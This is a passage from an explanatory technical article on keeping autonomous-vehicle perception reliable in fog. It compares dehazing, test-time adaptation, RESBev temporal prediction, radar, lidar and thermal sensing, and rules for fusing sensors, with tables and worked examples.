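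Results on other images vary more. In the review *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), dehazing aerial photographs changed a detector's mAP by −4.9 to +0.9 points, depending on the method. The worst methods left artefacts that interfered with detection. *From Fog to Failure* (2025) reports that dehazing improved detection on Foggy Cityscapes, the dataset its system was trained on, but that one of its two dehazers lowered mAP on other datasets. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025), which adjusts dehazing to the thickness of the fog, reports a mean mAP of 57 on real hazy photographs, higher than its baselines.

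Whether dehazing helps also depends on how the detector was trained. The drone study tracked a drone in a video with the heaviest simulated fog, with and without DehazeFormer. Its tracking score, MOTA, is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false detections and identity mix-ups) to real objects, so a perfect score is 1.

| Detector and training images | Foggy video | Restored video |
|---|---|---|
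| YOLO11n, clear only | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| YOLO11n, half foggy | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| YOLO11n, all foggy | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| YOLO11s, clear only | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| YOLO11s, half foggy | 0.58 | 0.11 |

Restoration improved both detectors that had trained only on clear images, but it harmed two of the three that had trained on fog, because the restored images differed from their training data. The scores come from a single video, so the size of each change means little, but the study found the same pattern in its detection tests. A manufacturer that adds a dehazer to a fog-trained detector may therefore make the system both slower and less accurate.

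### What restoration costs in time

At 30 frames per second, a system has 33 ms per frame. If restoration takes 20 ms and the detector has to wait for it, 13 ms remain. The largest YOLO26 model needs 11.8 ms on the processor Jocher and colleagues used, which leaves about 1 ms for everything else.

CorrGAN may need two passes through the recognition network, because many monitors use the network's own outputs to spot a bad image. With invented times of 5 ms for each pass, 3 ms for the noise classifier and 20 ms for the generator, the total is

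5 + 3 + 20 + 5 = 33 ms

and the whole frame is used up. Haque and colleagues do not report how long their method takes.

With two processors, the first can restore a new frame while the second searches the previous one for objects. The system then keeps up with the camera, but restoration still delays every result by 20 ms, in which a car at 25 m/s travels half a metre. That delay may be acceptable if restoration lets the system find a pedestrian much earlier, but not if the detector could have learned to find her in the foggy image.

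### Adapting the network during use

The third remedy changes the network while it is running. The simplest version updates the stored means and standard deviations, which no longer fit in fog. A running system can do this gradually after each frame:

new *μ* = (1 − *a*)·old *μ* + *a*·*μ* of the current frame

It updates *σ* similarly. When *a* is 0.1, the network takes 28 frames, almost a second, to replace 95% of the old value.

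This delay causes trouble when conditions change. Suppose a car with the imaginary edge-filter network leaves a fog bank, and a faint shadow on the road gives a filter response of 38. The shadow would score 0.43 with the statistics for clear air, and the detector would ignore it, but with the statistics left over from the fog it scores 0.81, the same as the pedestrian, and the car may brake unnecessarily.

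A larger *a* shortens the delay but bases the statistics on fewer frames. If the side of a white lorry fills the view, the image contains few edges, so the average response falls and the network amplifies the faint edges that remain. Schneider and colleagues got most of the benefit with batches of only eight images, but each was a different photograph. Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so eight of them provide much less information about what is typical. Pooling several cameras gives more variety, but if only one of them faces the sun, the batch mixes corruptions, and the correction hardly helped in Schneider and colleagues' mixed test.

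Other methods also adjust some of the network's weights, for example to make its answers more decisive. Without labels, they cannot check whether a more decisive answer is right. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) adapts detectors that search for objects named in a text. On corrupted COCO photographs, it improved the detector Grounding DINO for every corruption and severity level. At level 5, the most severe, all the methods compared in the paper still performed very badly because most of the predictions they had to learn from were unreliable.

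A network that changes on the road also complicates safety testing, because it is no longer quite the network that passed the manufacturer's tests before release.

### Predicting the scene from earlier frames

RESBev keeps its weights fixed and adapts through memory. Zhuo and colleagues designed it as an addition to existing bird's-eye-view networks.

1. From the previous map of features and the car's own movement, it predicts what the map should look like now.
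2. The ordinary network computes the current map from the camera images, which may be corrupted.
3. RESBev searches the current map for information that fits the prediction, and adds it with a learned weight between 0 and 1.

Zhuo and colleagues trained it on fog, brightness, lost frames and two kinds of digital attack. They then tested it on these five conditions and on five absent from its training: snow, darkness, noise, failed cameras and a third kind of attack. The table shows how well three networks marked the areas covered by vehicles, measured as IoU in per cent and averaged over three severity levels.

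| Network | Clean images, without RESBev | Familiar corruptions, without → with | Unfamiliar corruptions, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 10.0 → 29.0 | 9.2 → 28.8 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 15.5 → 32.8 | 16.0 → 33.1 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 23.4 → 38.8 | 24.6 → 39.5 |

The gains from RESBev are large, and just as large for unfamiliar corruptions, unlike the gains from augmentation in Mintun and colleagues' tests. They also lasted, with LSS plus RESBev scoring 28.4 after one foggy frame and 27.9 after 50 in a row.

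However, the scores are oddly similar across conditions. LSS with RESBev scored 28.5 in the mildest fog, 28.3 in the thickest, and 28.3 with four of the six cameras blacked out. This suggests that the result depends mostly on the prediction and only a little on the current picture. Another test supports this interpretation, since LSS scored 26.7 on the familiar corruptions with the prediction alone and 29.0 with the complete method.

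A predictor that works from earlier frames cannot foresee sudden events, such as a child running out from behind a van. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the third step to add them. An average over all vehicle areas would barely show whether this works, because most vehicles in a frame were also in the previous one. A separate score for objects that have just come into view would be more informative.

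One of the comparison figures is also hard to explain. Without RESBev, the camera-and-lidar network BEVFusion fell from 70.9 to 52.8 in darkness (NDS out of 100). In the RoboBEV tests, the same type of network fell only from 71 to 68, which is plausible because darkness does not affect lidar. If the 52.8 baseline is too low, the reported gain from RESBev is inflated.

RESBev slowed BEVFormer from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second, adding about 46 ms per frame. That is longer than the 33 ms between frames at 30 frames per second, though Zhuo and colleagues call the overhead limited. BEVFormer alone took about 370 ms per frame in this test, already more than the 350 ms limit for Saito and colleagues' driving computer to go from image capture to a finished plan.

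### What radar, lidar and thermal cameras keep

The other remedies work with whatever light reaches the camera. A second type of sensor can supply information that the camera never recorded.

**Radar** sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. At the usual frequency of 77 GHz, the waves are about 4 mm long. Fog droplets measure roughly 0.001 to 0.04 mm, which is too small to scatter the waves much. Glare from sunlight does not affect radar either. Radar measures distance and speed well, but it gives a much coarser picture than a camera and cannot read signs.

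**Thermal cameras** record the heat radiation that objects give off, so they work without daylight, and headlamps do not blind them as they would an ordinary camera. A pedestrian stands out on a cold night but less so against warm asphalt. The radiation has a wavelength of about 0.01 mm, similar to the size of fog droplets, so thick fog can block it as well as visible light.

**Lidar** brings its own laser light and therefore works in the dark, though a low sun shining into the sensor can add noise. Its weakness is that the light has to cross the fog twice. The share of an echo's power that survives is

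exp(−2·*α*·*R*)

where *R* is the distance to the object and *α* is the attenuation coefficient, like *β* for the camera. At 50 m visibility, *α* is 0.06 per metre.

| Distance | Contrast left for the camera | Echo power left for the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 20 m | 30% | 9% |
| 36 m | 12% | 1.3% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because a lidar can register very faint echoes. But the fog also sends back an echo, and when this is stronger than the object's, the lidar reports a point in the empty air close to the car. In Panwar and colleagues' simulation of this fog, the lidar returned almost nothing from beyond about 36 m. A car that relied on it, with a delay of 0.35 s and braking at 6 m/s², could stop within that distance from no more than about 68 km/h.

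Training on corrupted data helps lidar networks too. Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, paired each clean scan with a copy damaged by simulated rain, snow, noise, or extra or missing points. They used seven existing detectors to measure how much the damage affected each scan, and trained on the least affected scans first. They also made the networks narrower, which cut processing time by 14.4%. Average precision on corrupted scans rose by 4.03 points on average, which shows that a more robust detector does not have to be slower. The simulated corruptions did not include fog.

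The measured benefit of radar is surprisingly small. When Panwar and colleagues added it to a network that already used cameras and lidar, mAP rose by 1.0 point in light fog, 1.3 in moderate fog and 0.8 in dense fog. If radar had made up for what the other sensors lost in fog, the gain should have been largest in dense fog, but it was smallest there. The simulated radar faced forwards and covered only 43% of the labelled vehicles, which limited what it could add. The version with radar also seems to have had more training, which could explain part of the gain. The simulator didn't apply fog effects to the radar data, so the test doesn't show how well a real radar works in fog.

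### When sensors disagree

In thick fog, a radar may report an obstacle where the camera shows only grey. The car's software then has to select which sensor to rely on. Critics of extra sensors argue that such conflicts make a car brake for nonexistent obstacles or ignore real ones. This argument favours camera-only cars such as those made by Tesla, which removed radar from its vehicles.

Suppose that in fog a camera misses 40% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of frames, while a radar misses 20% and raises a false alarm in 2%. Suppose also that their errors are independent.

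| Rule for braking | Missed obstacles | Frames with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera reports an obstacle | 40% | 1% |
| Either sensor reports one | 8% | 3% |
| Both sensors report one | 52% | 0.02% |

Adding a sensor can make a car worse, as critics say. Braking only when both the camera and the radar detect an obstacle misses more obstacles than the camera does alone, and braking when either one does triples the false alarms. But removing the radar still leaves uncertainty, because a camera-only car in the same fog misses 40% of obstacles and has no second reading to reveal the misses.

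A better rule weights each sensor according to its condition, so that the radar counts for more in fog and the camera for more in clear air. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) tests this idea on aerial photographs of vehicles taken in visible and infrared light. Its network uses an estimate of each image's reliability to help choose which of several specialised parts to use. Under simulated damage, it kept 97.1% of its score on clean images, compared with 94.2% for a version that chose only by image content and 92.0% for the ordinary detector. All three had trained on blurred and noisy images, so the estimate gave a benefit beyond that of augmentation alone. However, the network has to judge reliability correctly, and detecting degradation in thin fog is still an unsolved problem.

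Conflicts between sensors have been milder in tests than critics suggest. In the RoboBEV tests, dark camera images barely hurt a network that combined camera and lidar data. Losing most of the lidar data harmed such a network far more, even though its cameras still worked. Engineers therefore have to train and test a combined system with each sensor degraded in turn, or the car may come to depend on a sensor they added as a backup.
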